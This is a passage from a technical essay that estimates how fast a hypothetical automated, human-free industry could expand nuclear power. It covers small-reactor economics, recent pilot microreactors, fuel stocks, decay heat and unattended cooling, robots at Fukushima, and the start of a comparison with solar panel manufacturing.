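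At a learning rate of 15 per cent, a maker of 100 MWe reactors would break even after building only about 5 GWe, while a maker of 1 MWe reactors would need to build 130 GWe, a third of the world's present nuclear capacity.

These numbers are very sensitive to the exponent. For a 100 MWe reactor and 15 per cent learning, an exponent of 0.7 gives 19 units and an exponent of 0.5 gives 136. Designers of small reactors also object that their reactors are simpler than large ones, not just scaled-down versions of them. Some have no coolant pumps, for example, because the water circulates by itself as it heats and cools. If they are simpler, the first unit costs less than the rule predicts.

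The table also favours small reactors by assuming that builders of large reactors learn nothing, which fits the American record but not the Chinese one. If both kinds have the same learning rate and the industry builds the same total capacity of each, the small reactor is cheaper only when *b* is greater than 0.4, a learning rate above 24 per cent. If the rates are instead 15 per cent for the small reactor and 5 per cent for the large one, a 100 MWe design matches the large one on cost after about 107 units, or 11 GWe.

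An industry without people would need to save machine time, energy and materials rather than money. Practice at building reactors mostly reduces hours of work and spoiled parts, and it reduces the steel needed much less. Robots could share lessons between sites, so they would depend less than human crews do on building many units to improve.

### Small power reactors so far

The best-known small reactor projects have run late, and utilities cancelled one of them before construction.

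| Project | Output | Construction began | Planned operation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov, Russia | 70 MWe from two reactors | April 2007 | 2010 | Reached the grid in December 2019 |
| HTR-PM, China | 210 MWe from two reactors | December 2012 | 2017 | Reached the grid in December 2021 |
| Linglong One, China | 125 MWe | July 2021 | First half of 2026 | Finished its cold test in October 2025 |
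| NuScale plant for Utah utilities | 462 MWe from six reactors | Never | 2029 | Cancelled in November 2023 |
| BWRX-300 at Darlington, Canada | 300 MWe | May 2025 | 2028, later 2030 | Under construction |

Building a reactor indoors or in a dock does not protect the project from problems at the company building it. Akademik Lomonosov, a floating power station that now supplies the Russian Arctic port of Pevek, should have been an easy case for factory production, because shipyards built it and its reactors closely resemble those of Russian icebreakers. But the first yard gave up the job to concentrate on military work, and the second ran into financial trouble.

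China's HTR-PM plant uses two helium-cooled reactors to drive one turbine. Manufacturers had to make several of the plant's components for the first time, including the steam generators, and construction took nine years instead of about four. The plant entered commercial operation two years after it was connected to the grid. The successor design connects six of the same reactors to a single large turbine, which recovers some of the economies of scale lost by using small reactors.

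Linglong One is a small pressurised water reactor on the island of Hainan. Its owner planned to build it in 58 months. Even on that schedule, it would take nearly as long as Zhangzhou 2, a Chinese reactor about nine times as powerful, which took 62 months.

The NuScale plant was planned for Idaho and would have sold power to a group of utilities based in Utah. Its target price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after subsidies, and too few towns signed up to buy the electricity. Its last cost estimate was $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The project failed because of its cost before anyone could test how quickly its modules could be assembled.

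Darlington will be the best test of learning, because Ontario has approved four identical reactors there. The total budget is C$20.9 billion, including C$6.1 billion for the first reactor and C$1.6 billion for shared facilities. That leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three reactors, which implies a learning rate of about 20 per cent. This rate is based on planned costs, and builders of large reactors have often planned for savings they did not achieve.

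All the completed projects were first units, which are slow to build at any size, as the first AP1000s were. They are good evidence that being small does not make a first reactor quick to build, but they don't indicate how long the fiftieth would take.

### The American pilot programme

Microreactor developers have moved much faster, at least in reaching the first chain reaction, called criticality. In 2025 the US government set a target of three new test reactors reaching criticality by 4 July 2026, and four did. Garrish's *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, slides from the US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, gives the details.

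| Reactor | First chain reaction in 2026 | Heat output | Fuel enrichment | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Under 100 W | 19.75% | A 0.27 MWe reactor in 2027 |
| Valar Ward 250 | 18 June | Near zero, then 100 kW on 2 July | 19.75% | Tests at higher power |
| Deployable Energy Unity | 30 June | Under 1 W | Under 5% | Full power by July 2027 |
| Aalo-X | 4 July | Under 10 W | 4.95% | Full power of about 10 MWe in 2027 |

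Three of the four produced less heat than an incandescent light bulb. Engineers call these zero-power tests, because the chain reaction sustains itself but hardly warms the core. Mark-0 and Aalo-X ran without coolant. A large power reactor gives off about 3 GW of heat, at least thirty million times as much as Mark-0 did.

Such a test confirms that the designers calculated neutron behaviour correctly. It also shows that a small company can obtain fuel, pass a safety review and assemble a core quickly. Aalo's president told the Department of Energy (2026) that the company went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. But reaching criticality has never been the slow part of nuclear power. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked the first reactor in under three weeks and ran it at half a watt. It took nine more years for a reactor to generate electricity, and nearly twelve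 for one to supply a grid.

Ward 250 is the only one of the four that has generated electricity. Its helium carried heat to a thermoelectric generator, which has no moving parts and turns a small share of heat into current. The current ran a desktop computer. Nuclear Engineering International reports about 100 kW of electricity, but that was the heat output. Move the Needle puts the electricity at around 10 kW. The slides give 100 kW as full power, while Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage* gives 37 per cent of full power. The 37 per cent figure fits better, since the slides elsewhere rate the reactor at roughly 250 kW.

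Valar's commercial reactor is meant to produce 5 MWe, about 500 times as much as the demonstration. To reach that, the company will have to replace the thermoelectric generator with a gas turbine or a steam system.

Other companies in the programme have taken longer. Oklo's Groves became the fifth test reactor to go critical on 5 August, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). It is another zero-power assembly, built as a step towards making medical isotopes. In late 2025, Radiant's Kaleidos was due to run for the equivalent of 60 days at full power during 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The progress so far* (2025). By 7 December 2026, its operators had loaded about half the fuel. They hoped to reach a third of full power by the end of the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor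 to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026). A continuous run of at least 150 hours at full power was to follow.

Even that run would last less than a week. A reactor that an industry can depend on has to remove heat for years while radiation gradually damages its fuel and steel, and turn that heat into electricity with machines that wear out. Operators must also be able to repair and refuel the reactor once it is highly radioactive. None of the pilot reactors has yet tested any of this for long, and the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone* notes that they are for testing, not commercial power.

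The companies nevertheless plan to grow about as fast as automated industry does in the forecasts. Aalo wants more than 1 GW by the end of 2030, which would require doubling its capacity about every six months from a single 10 MWe reactor in mid-2027. Valar talks of eventually making several reactors a week. In support, it says that its first experimental core took two years and Ward 250 took seven months, but those were different machines, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly the company could build more copies of either.

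Building two 5 MWe reactors a week also adds only about 0.5 GWe a year, equivalent to one large reactor every two years. To add 1 GWe a year with a 1 MWe design like Kaleidos, factories would have to finish nearly three reactors a day.

### Army, floating and naval reactors

The idea of a reactor that arrives in pieces and starts within months is more than sixty years old. The US Army built eight small reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly for remote bases. One of them, PM-2A, powered Camp Century, a base inside the Greenland ice sheet. Alco Products, a locomotive maker, received the contract in early 1959 and tested the plant before shipping it. Soldiers hauled the pieces across the ice and assembled them in about eleven weeks, and the reactor first went critical in October 1960.

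PM-2A shows that a crew can assemble a factory-made reactor in under three months, in very bad conditions. However, the reactor had been ordered more than a year and a half earlier, so most of the project's time went into design, manufacture and testing. At the first start-up, radiation outside the shield was too high, and the crew had to add shielding before the reactor entered regular service in early 1961. It ran until 1963, when the Army removed it.

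A similar reactor ran at McMurdo Station in Antarctica from 1962 to 1972, with frequent shutdowns, and closed after engineers suspected corrosion. The Army concluded that diesel generators were cheaper to run and ended the programme in 1977. An isolated industry with no oil could not fall back on diesel generators, and its reactors would need the same repairs.

Factory production does not require small reactors. In 1972 Westinghouse and Tenneco, which owned a large shipyard, founded Offshore Power Systems to build 1,150 MWe plants on barges. They planned to build four a year, or 4.6 GWe, at one yard in Jacksonville, Florida, and tow them to moorings off the coast. A New Jersey utility ordered four plants but cancelled them in 1978, after growth in electricity demand had slowed. The US regulator approved the manufacture of eight in 1982, but by then the company had no customers, and it never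 built a plant.

A dedicated reactor factory is worth its cost only if it has a steady stream of orders, and Offshore Power Systems lost its orders before it could start production. An automated industry that doubled every year or two would keep ordering reactors for its own use, so in this respect it would suit factory production better than any electricity market has.

Only navies have a long record of building small reactors in series. The United States put one design, the S5W, into 98 submarines between 1959 and the mid-1970s. For several years in the 1960s, American yards delivered more than five nuclear submarines a year. According to Radiant's announcement, the US Navy's reactors have run for more than 7,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Small reactors can therefore be built repeatedly and run reliably, given highly trained crews and very strict standards.

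Yet each S5W drove its submarine with only about 11 MW, so all 98 together delivered 1.1 GW, the output of one large power station. Military reactors also use very highly enriched uranium, which lets a compact core last for many years but would be a poor use of a scarce resource in a growing fleet.

Russia's newest icebreakers, each with two RITM-200 reactors, give better evidence of learning. *Arktika*, the first, took about seven years from keel laying to delivery in 2020, and *Yakutia*, the fourth, took under five. The times cover whole ships, so the reactors account for only part of the gain, and five years is still no shorter than the time it takes to build a large Chinese power plant.

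### Uranium, enrichment and steel

A small core wastes more neutrons, because more of them reach the surface and escape. For a simple spherical core of radius *r*, the number that escape for each one absorbed inside is roughly

(π*M*/*r*)²,

where *M* is a measure of how far neutrons travel, about 8 centimetres in a water-cooled core. With a radius of 2 metres, the loss is 1.6 per cent. With a radius of half a metre, it is 25 per cent. Designers surround the core with a reflector that sends many neutrons back, but they usually still have to enrich the fuel further or replace it sooner.

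The effect of small reactors on uranium supply depends on their design. HTR-PM uses fuel enriched to 8.5 per cent, but each tonne of fuel gives about 90,000 megawatt-days of heat, and 42 per cent of that heat becomes electricity. It therefore needs about 145 tonnes of natural uranium per GWe per year, slightly less than the 170 tonnes an ordinary reactor needs. Aalo and Deployable Energy don't use fuel with higher enrichment, so the shortage of HALEU doesn't affect them.

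Microreactors that carry five years of fuel at once need much more natural uranium and enrichment per gigawatt for their first cores than large reactors do. If the fuel is enriched to 19.75 per cent and yields 100,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, about twice as much as ordinary fuel, and a third of the heat becomes electricity, a first core for 1 GWe of these reactors would contain 46 tonnes of fuel. Making it would take about 1,900 tonnes of natural uranium and 1.9 million SWU, compared with 450 tonnes and 270,000 SWU for a large reactor. The world's present enrichment plants could supply only about 33 GWe of such cores a year.

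Long-lasting fuel is convenient at a remote base but ties up uranium that a growing fleet could use in new reactors. If the world's 400 GWe of capacity began to double every year with these microreactors, the 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium would last for about three and a half doublings instead of nearly five. A lower energy yield per tonne of fuel would reduce the number of doublings further.

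Steel follows a similar pattern. A wider pressure vessel needs a thicker wall, so ten small vessels need no more steel than one large vessel with the same total volume at the same pressure. The steel needed per unit of power therefore depends on how much power each cubic metre produces. HTR-PM's core produces about a thirtieth as much heat per cubic metre as the core of an ordinary pressurised water reactor. Each of its two vessels weighs more than 600 tonnes, which comes to nearly 6,000 tonnes per GWe, over ten times the figure for an AP1000.

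Very small plants also need more material around the core per unit of power. PM-2A weighed at least 300 tonnes and produced at most 2 MWe, which is at least 150,000 tonnes per GWe. An older large reactor plant contains 36,000 tonnes of steel per GWe.

### How much delay a factory could remove

In the fastest Japanese build, structure and installation took about 30 of the 39 months. A factory can take over this work and some of the testing, so a small reactor might need only a few months on site, as PM-2A did. The vessel, pumps and steam generators would still take time to make, although smaller vessels would suit smaller presses and a factory could keep finished parts in stock. The design would also still have to be settled and faults in the first unit fixed, and these tasks have caused much of the delay in practice.

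One year from order to power seems an optimistic but reasonable target for a mature automated factory. The next table applies the earlier growth formula to that target. It assumes that the energy needed to build a reactor follows the same 0.6 rule as cost, and that the fleet puts all its output into building more reactors.

| Reactor | Energy payback time (years) | Build time | Shortest doubling time (years) |
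|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MWe, recent Chinese pace | 0.6 | 62 months | 1.6 |
| 1,000 MWe, built by robots | 0.6 | 2 to 3 years | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 300 MWe, factory-built | 1.0 | 1 year | 1.0 |
| 100 MWe, factory-built | 1.5 | 1 year | 1.4 |
| 10 MWe, factory-built | 3.8 | 1 year | 3.0 |
| 1 MWe, factory-built | 9.5 | 1 year | 6.9 |

A factory-built reactor of 100 to 300 MWe would do better than today's best large reactors, but would have little or no advantage over large ones built by robots. Below about 50 MWe, the extra energy needed to build each GWe of capacity outweighs the time saved. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because the 0.6 rule becomes unreliable over such a wide range of sizes. Judging by the weight of PM-2A, a very small plant might need four times as much energy per GWe as a large one, which would give a doubling time of about two years.

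Microreactors would be most useful at the beginning. An industry that started with ten 1 MWe units could lose one to a fault and keep 90 per cent of its power, whereas one with a single reactor would stop if that reactor failed. It could add capacity in small steps and move to larger reactors as its forges and factories grew. After five doublings it would need 320 MWe, enough to use its first 300 MWe reactor.

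## Running reactors and fuel reserves without people

Keeping a reactor running is a much smaller task than building one. An automated industry that took over existing plants would need fuel, spare parts and a replacement for the crews, but it could go for years without enriching uranium or forging reactor vessels. Replacing the crews' maintenance work would be much harder than storing fuel, and a reactor that shuts down for lack of maintenance still needs cooling.

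### How long a stock of fuel would last

A 1 GWe reactor uses up to 20 tonnes of uranium fuel a year, so ten years takes about 200 tonnes. For a typical pressurised water reactor, that is roughly 440 assemblies, each about 21 centimetres square and four metres long. They would weigh about 300 tonnes, including the oxygen, zirconium and steel, and would fill only 80 cubic metres if packed side by side. A real store would space them out so that a flood could not start a chain reaction. Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive, and the sealed rods should keep for decades in dry air.

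French operators usually replace a third of the core every year, according to La Radioactivité's *The embers of fission*. The average interval between refuelings is about 18 months, according to *Uranium market*, a page by the uranium investment company Yellow Cake. At that interval, robots would have to open the reactor six or seven times in ten years.

Current stocks of finished fuel are far smaller than a ten-year supply. The table takes end-2025 stocks from the EIA's *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), a US government survey, and compares them with the average amount American reactors loaded each year from 2021 to 2025. The survey measures every form of uranium by the amount of natural uranium oxide needed to make it.

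| Stock held by US reactor owners | Million pounds of oxide | Years of supply | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished fuel | 7.8 | 0.2 | None |
| Enriched hexafluoride | 51.8 | 1.2 | Fabrication |
| Natural hexafluoride | 36.1 | 0.8 | Enrichment, fabrication |
| Concentrate | 22.6 | 0.5 | Conversion, enrichment, fabrication |
| Total | 118.3 | 2.6 | |

The finished fuel would last about nine weeks. Reactors also have fuel in their cores, and because they are refuelled every 18 months, the average reactor is nine months from its next refuelling. If every fuel plant stopped, the American fleet could therefore run for about eleven months on average, or about two years if the fabrication plants alone kept working.

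An industry that took over these reactors would not get a complete fuel supply chain. The EIA reports that in 2025 only 7 per cent of the uranium delivered to the reactors' owners came from the United States, and foreign companies supplied 77 per cent of the enrichment. The European Union imports all its fresh uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

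A small industry could run much longer on the same stock. The finished fuel and enriched hexafluoride in the table are equivalent to about 22,900 tonnes of natural uranium, enough to refuel a single 1 GWe reactor for 135 years.

### Why a stock cannot sustain doubling

A growing fleet uses up fuel much faster, because each new GWe needs a first core of about 80 tonnes, as much as four years of reloads. For finished fuel, the earlier formula for the uranium used while a fleet grows from *C*₀ to *C*₁ GWe at rate *g* becomes, in tonnes,

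(*C*₁ − *C*₀) × (20/*g* + 80).

The table shows how long a stock would last an industry that starts with one fuelled 1 GWe reactor.

| Finished fuel in stock (tonnes) | No growth | Doubling every three years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 years | 3.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 2,000 | 100 years | 11 years | 4.3 years |
| 20,000 | 1,000 years | 21 years | 7.5 years |

If an industry doubles every year, a fuel stock a hundred times larger lasts only six years longer. A stock can still give the industry time to build its own fuel plants, which might take up to five years. An industry that started at 1 GWe and doubled every three years would need about 360 tonnes of fuel for those five years. American reactor owners hold roughly 330 tonnes of finished fuel, though each assembly fits only certain reactors. If the industry doubled every year, it would need almost 3,400 tonnes.

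An industry would benefit more from inheriting spare reactors than from inheriting a larger fuel store. If it initially used 1 GWe and could draw on the world's 400 GWe of reactors, its electricity use could double more than eight times before it had to build a reactor. Those reactors would already contain fuel, so they would need only reloads. This would be possible only if nobody else used the electricity, and the idle reactors would still need maintenance.

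### The work people do at a plant

A large American reactor typically employs 500 to 800 people, and up to a thousand more may arrive for a refuelling shutdown. Only a small share operate the controls. While a plant runs steadily, automatic systems already control its temperature, pressure and water level. Operators mainly watch for faults, change the power level and decide how to respond to alarms.

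Water chemistry should also be fairly easy to automate. In a pressurised water reactor, the crew adds boric acid to absorb neutrons and gradually removes it as the fuel is used up. The crew also keeps the water slightly alkaline and free of oxygen to limit corrosion. Instruments can measure most of this continuously, and pumps can add the chemicals. The industry would need only small amounts of boric acid, lithium hydroxide and the resins that clean the water.

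Refuelling is already partly mechanical. The crew unbolts the vessel's lid and lifts it off under water deep enough to block the radiation. A machine then picks up each spent assembly and sends it through a tube to a pool in the next building, as La Radioactivité describes. In CANDU reactors, remotely controlled machines change the fuel while the reactor runs. An automated industry using the more common designs would also need machines to handle the lid, bolts and seals, and to free any stuck assembly.

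Robots also do part of the inspection. They push electromagnetic probes through the thousands of tubes in a steam generator to find cracks, but people usually install the robots and check the results. Missed inspections can be dangerous even when the plant seems to be running normally. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a steel liner less than a centimetre thick to hold back the coolant.

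Replacing worn pumps and valves is probably the hardest job to automate. A plant has thousands of valves, many in cramped rooms or under insulation, and designers placed them for people to work on by hand. A worker may have to cut out a valve, weld in another and test the joint in a room that no robot has a map of. Lee's argument about the last 1 per cent of each job applies strongly here.

New plants could make the work easier by putting pumps and valves in standard modules that a robot can pull out. In 1998, operators at the JET fusion experiment in England used remotely controlled arms to replace a large set of components inside its radioactive vessel without sending anyone in. That work relied on people to guide every movement and on components designed for remote handling, and inherited plants would have neither.

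Paperwork takes up a lot of the crew's time, and AI is already reducing it. Most of the 94 American reactors have adopted AI tools this year, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one of these tools, an assistant called NIVA that was trained on 53 million pages of public regulatory records. Such tools look up how a plant solved earlier problems and help draft documents for the regulator.

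Trey Lauderdale, who heads the company that develops NIVA, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time because of the regulations and the risk. His forecast is about what regulators and owners will accept, so it is weaker evidence about what the software could do. The tools do no physical work.

### Tests of automatic control

The most direct recent test took place at PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana that produces about 10 kW of heat. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how the team linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. First, an ordinary digital controller adjusted the reactor's power remotely. The team then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model ran inside a simulation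 of the reactor and moved one auxiliary control rod to smooth out small changes in power.

The system held the power steady without anyone on site moving the rod by hand, as the American Nuclear Society's *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* also reports. The reactor's own safety systems could overrule it throughout. The test is evidence that learned software can control a chain reaction, but under very easy conditions. A large power reactor produces 300,000 times as much heat, and the test did not involve a turbine, a broken pump or a false sensor reading.

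Other recent work has used simulated reactors. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026), from the University of New Mexico, tested neural networks on a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of a planned microreactor. The microreactor's designers calculate that it could run for 5.6 years at 10 MW of heat or 92 years at 1 MW. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a simulated salt-cooled reactor. Its test cases included long-term wear and a sudden shock to the system.

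Researchers have tried neural networks for reactor control since the 1990s. According to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), several studies found that controllers trained with reinforcement learning followed changes in power more closely than standard controllers with fixed settings. The paper also warns that a general AI model can rely too much on patterns from its training, whereas a reactor controller must treat current sensor readings and safety margins as hard limits. The PUR-1 team addressed this by keeping the safety systems separate from the learned software, and an automated industry could do the same.

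Much of the research aims to reduce staffing costs while keeping people in charge. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) profiles a former naval officer at MIT who works on remote and autonomous control partly because nuclear power has to compete on price. SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* reports that PUR-1's associate director, Stylianos Chatzidakis, imagines staff in a distant control room watching several reactors at once. Automating control therefore looks achievable, and robots that can maintain a whole plant would be the larger advance.

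### What happens when nobody responds

An unattended reactor would probably run until a fault triggered its automatic shutdown. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in even if the power fails, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Reactors sometimes shut down unexpectedly even with skilled crews, so an unattended plant would need a way to find the fault, repair it and restart.

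After shutdown, the fuel still produces heat from radioactive decay, known as decay heat. A textbook formula gives this heat as a share of the earlier full power:

0.066 × (*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2),

where *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The table applies it to a 1 GWe reactor, which produces 3 GW of heat, after 500 days at full power. The last column shows how much water the reactor would boil away if it had no other cooling.

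| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat (MW) | Water boiled away (tonnes an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 | 270 |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 33 | 45 |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 15 | 20 |
| 30 days | 0.15% | 4.5 | 6 |
| 1 year | 0.03% | 1 | 1.4 |

Other published figures for decay heat are somewhat higher. La Radioactivité gives 7 per cent after a second and 1.5 per cent after an hour, while Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, based on a US Department of Energy handbook, gives about 1 per cent after a day. Clefs CEA's *Safety and residual power* (2001) puts the uncertainty at around 10 per cent soon after shutdown, and engineers add up to three times the uncertainty as a margin. By any of these figures, cooling is most urgent in the first days. After a month, one small pump could supply enough water.

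Most plants rely on outside electricity to run their cooling pumps after shutdown, with diesel generators and batteries as backup. After the Fukushima accident, the French regulator ASN reviewed what would happen if a plant lost all three. The water would take more than 24 hours to fall below the top of the fuel if the coolant circuit was closed, but only a few hours in some reactors if it was open for maintenance. A reactor is therefore most vulnerable during some of the maintenance that robots would have to do. Fuel in the storage pool could be uncovered within a day and a half.

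The French operator EDF proposed giving each reactor an extra diesel generator that could power essential equipment for 48 hours. It also planned new water supplies, such as wells and ponds. Its emergency plans depended on trained staff and crisis teams. An automated industry would have to replace these people with robots stationed on site, and without oil it would also need another source of backup power. A battery that supplied 3 MW for 48 hours would need to store 144 MWh, which is an ordinary size for a modern grid battery.

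A power failure would be more dangerous on an all-nuclear grid, because it could shut down every reactor at once and leave them all needing backup power. The industry could reduce this risk by dividing its grid into sections and keeping some solar panels or other generators for emergencies.

### Cooling without pumps

Some reactors can remove decay heat without pumps, using gravity, natural circulation or conduction. If an AP1000 loses power, water from a tank above the reactor runs down the outside of its steel containment and carries the heat away. The design allows 72 hours before anyone has to refill the tank or take other action, so an automated industry would have three days to repair a robot or bring in another.

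In 2023, engineers tested China's HTR-PM by cutting power to the cooling systems of its two reactors in turn, while each was producing 200 MW of heat. Both cooled down without emergency pumps or human action, because their cores are large for the heat they produce and their fuel withstands very high temperatures. The drawback is that their vessels are much heavier.

Microreactors are easier to cool passively, since a small core has more surface for each unit of heat. An unattended industry might reasonably accept a bulkier reactor in exchange for days or weeks of safety without repairs. Passive cooling protects the core after a fault, but the industry would still have to replace the broken part and restart the reactor.

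### Fukushima and the limits of robots

When the 2011 earthquake struck Fukushima Daiichi, the control rods entered the cores as intended and shut the reactors down, according to the American Nuclear Society. The earthquake also cut off outside power, and emergency diesel generators took over. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, and three reactors lost generator power. Workers connected car batteries to read the instruments and tried to pump in water with fire engines, but all three cores melted. Nearby, one surviving air-cooled generator supplied enough power to save two other reactors. According to La Radioactivité, cooling failure after shutdown is the leading cause of serious reactor accidents, ahead of loss of control over the chain reaction.

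The damaged reactors then became a severe test for robots. Radiation builds up electric charge in the insulating layers of computer chips until the chips no longer switch properly. It also clouds camera lenses and makes cable insulation brittle. Clefs CEA notes that designers must keep the dose to a plant's wiring and electronics below the level that would stop them working.

In 2017, a cleaning robot entered the containment of Fukushima's second reactor, where operators estimated the dose rate at up to 650 sieverts an hour. It was built to withstand a total of 1,000 sieverts, or about an hour and a half at that rate. Operators withdrew it after two hours because its camera was failing. Robots also failed for reasons other than radiation. A second one, sent in a week later, got stuck on debris, and earlier ones had failed because of snagged cables or blocked paths.

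Progress since then has been slow. In November 2024 and April 2025, the operator used remote equipment to retrieve two samples of melted fuel, together weighing less than a gram. The three reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of debris. An early attempt stopped because workers had assembled the equipment's push-pipes in the wrong order.

Radiation is much less of an obstacle in an undamaged plant. At 10 millisieverts an hour, which is high for a work area, a robot that could tolerate 100 sieverts would last more than a year. A person there would reach a typical yearly limit of 20 millisieverts in two hours. Robots are therefore better suited than people to routine work near a reactor, but today's robots cannot reliably clean up after a meltdown.

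### Spent fuel and cooling water

Spent fuel can be managed without people sooner than a reactor can. The fuel first stays in the closed reactor vessel for three or four days, according to Clefs CEA. This wait depends on decay heat, and a 4 per cent error in estimating that heat can add another day, so faster robots could shorten this part of refuelling only slightly. The fuel then spends several years in a pool, which needs pumps, or at least water to replace what boils away.

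Three years after leaving the reactor, spent fuel gives off only about 2 kW of heat per tonne, according to the European Nuclear Society's *residual heat*. Operators can eventually move it to steel and concrete casks, which are cooled by natural airflow. About 14 casks would hold the fuel that a 1 GWe reactor uses in ten years. The casks need no power or water, so an industry could leave them alone for decades apart from occasional checks. A fast-growing fleet would also have little spent fuel for its size, because most of its reactors would be new.

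Running reactors need large amounts of cooling water. A 1 GWe plant sheds about 2 GW of heat, so if it draws water from a river or the sea and returns it 10°C warmer, it needs about 48 tonnes a second. At that rate, 400 GWe would need slightly more water than the Mississippi carries. A plant with a cooling tower needs much less, roughly 0.6 to 0.8 tonnes a second, but most of it evaporates. Coastal sites would suit a growing industry best, though robots would have to control corrosion and keep the intakes clear.

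Blocked intakes already shut down reactors. In August 2025, jellyfish clogged the filters at Gravelines in France, and four reactors shut down automatically. ASN's review gives an expected time of about a day to restore the cooling water at a coastal plant. In the shutdown states covered by the review, the core of the Flamanville EPR would stay under water for several days, which leaves a reasonable margin if robots can clear the intake.

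### Which safety measures an industry could drop

An industry without workers could drop changing rooms, protective clothing, breathable air in control rooms and limits on workers' radiation doses. It could also use thinner shielding in some places, provided the electronics stayed within their radiation limits. Evacuation plans and limits on radioactive releases protect the public, so they would still matter wherever people lived within reach of an accident.

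Other measures protect the industry's own capital. The industry would still need reliable shutdown and cooling, because a melted core destroys a plant that took years to build. It would also have good reason to keep the containment, because contaminated machines are harder to repair and radioactive dust could spread to nearby factories, where it might damage sensitive equipment or spoil products such as chips.

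How much accidents slow the growth of a reactor fleet depends mainly on how far the damage spreads. Five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one every 4,000 reactor-years. Suppose an automated industry did forty times worse and lost 1 per cent of its reactors every year. A fleet that would otherwise double every two years would take only about three weeks longer to do so. But if each accident also disabled five neighbouring reactors, the fleet would lose 6 per cent a year and take 2.4 years to double.

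Past accidents suggest that the other reactors at a site can survive, at least with human help. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the other three reactors there returned to service, and the last ran until 2000. But several of the remote-controlled machines sent to clear radioactive debris from the roof failed, and more than 3,000 soldiers did much of the work by hand, often for only a minute or two each. An industry without people would have no such workers, so it would do better to space its reactors widely and be prepared to abandon a contaminated site.

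## Nuclear compared with solar and wind

Solar panels and wind turbines avoid some of fission's hardest problems. They need no fuel, they have no decay heat to remove, and when one fails the others keep running. However, they use far more land and material for the same output, and they produce little or nothing on a still night. With today's technology, solar and nuclear power would let an automated industry grow at about the same rate. But solar equipment could become much lighter and quicker to build, and nobody has worked out whether the same is true of reactors.

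### From quartz to solar panel

Most solar panels use crystalline silicon. Manufacturers heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace to make silicon that is about 99 per cent pure. Solar cells need much purer silicon, so chemical plants react this silicon with hydrogen chloride to form a liquid, distil the liquid, and deposit pure silicon, called polysilicon, from its vapour onto hot rods. A newer method grows polysilicon as small granules in a stream of gas. That method has 15 per cent of the market and may reach 28 per cent within ten years, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, an article on the solar industry's technology roadmap.

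Next, machines melt the polysilicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single large crystal. They trim the crystal and slice it with diamond-coated wire into wafers about an eighth of a millimetre thick. pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) reports that thinner wires now waste less silicon as sawdust, and that the trimmings are pure enough to melt down for new crystals. The roadmap's projections imply that panels now take 1.7 to 1.9 grams of polysilicon per watt, and that the amount will fall by about a quarter in ten years.

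Machines make a wafer into a cell by roughening its surface to reflect less light and adding traces of boron and phosphorus so that light drives a current through it. They then deposit thin coatings and print silver contacts. Assembly lines connect the cells and seal them into panels between two sheets of glass, or between glass and plastic. The panels produce direct current, which an inverter (a box of power transistors, capacitors and control chips) turns into the alternating current that most grids use.

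To match the yearly output of a 1 GWe reactor, a solar farm would need 5 to 7 GW of panels, depending on how sunny the site is. That is about 9 to 12 million panels, made from 9,000 to 13,000 tonnes of polysilicon and 200,000 to 300,000 tonnes of glass. The glass alone would weigh about as much as the steel and concrete in an older reactor plant.

Some of these stages are much harder than others. Polysilicon plants need heavy investment, skilled labour, and cheap electricity and heat, while cell factories need advanced equipment and engineers to run it, according to the energy news site evwind. Panel assembly takes less skill. China makes about 85 per cent of the world's panels, according to the Hong Kong university HKUST (2025). Götz, Deuber and colleagues (2026) drew on assessments of 83 factories to compile the standard inventory of what each manufacturing step uses, and 82 of those factories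 are in China, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS Updates PV Life Cycle Data for Sustainability*. One large economy can therefore run the whole chain, but this is little evidence of how small such an economy could be.

Cadmium telluride panels take fewer steps to make than silicon panels. A single factory can coat a sheet of glass with the light-absorbing layer and finish the panel within hours, without growing silicon crystals or cutting them into wafers. However, tellurium is a rare by-product of copper refining, so an industry could not double its output of these panels many times.

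### From steel to wind turbine

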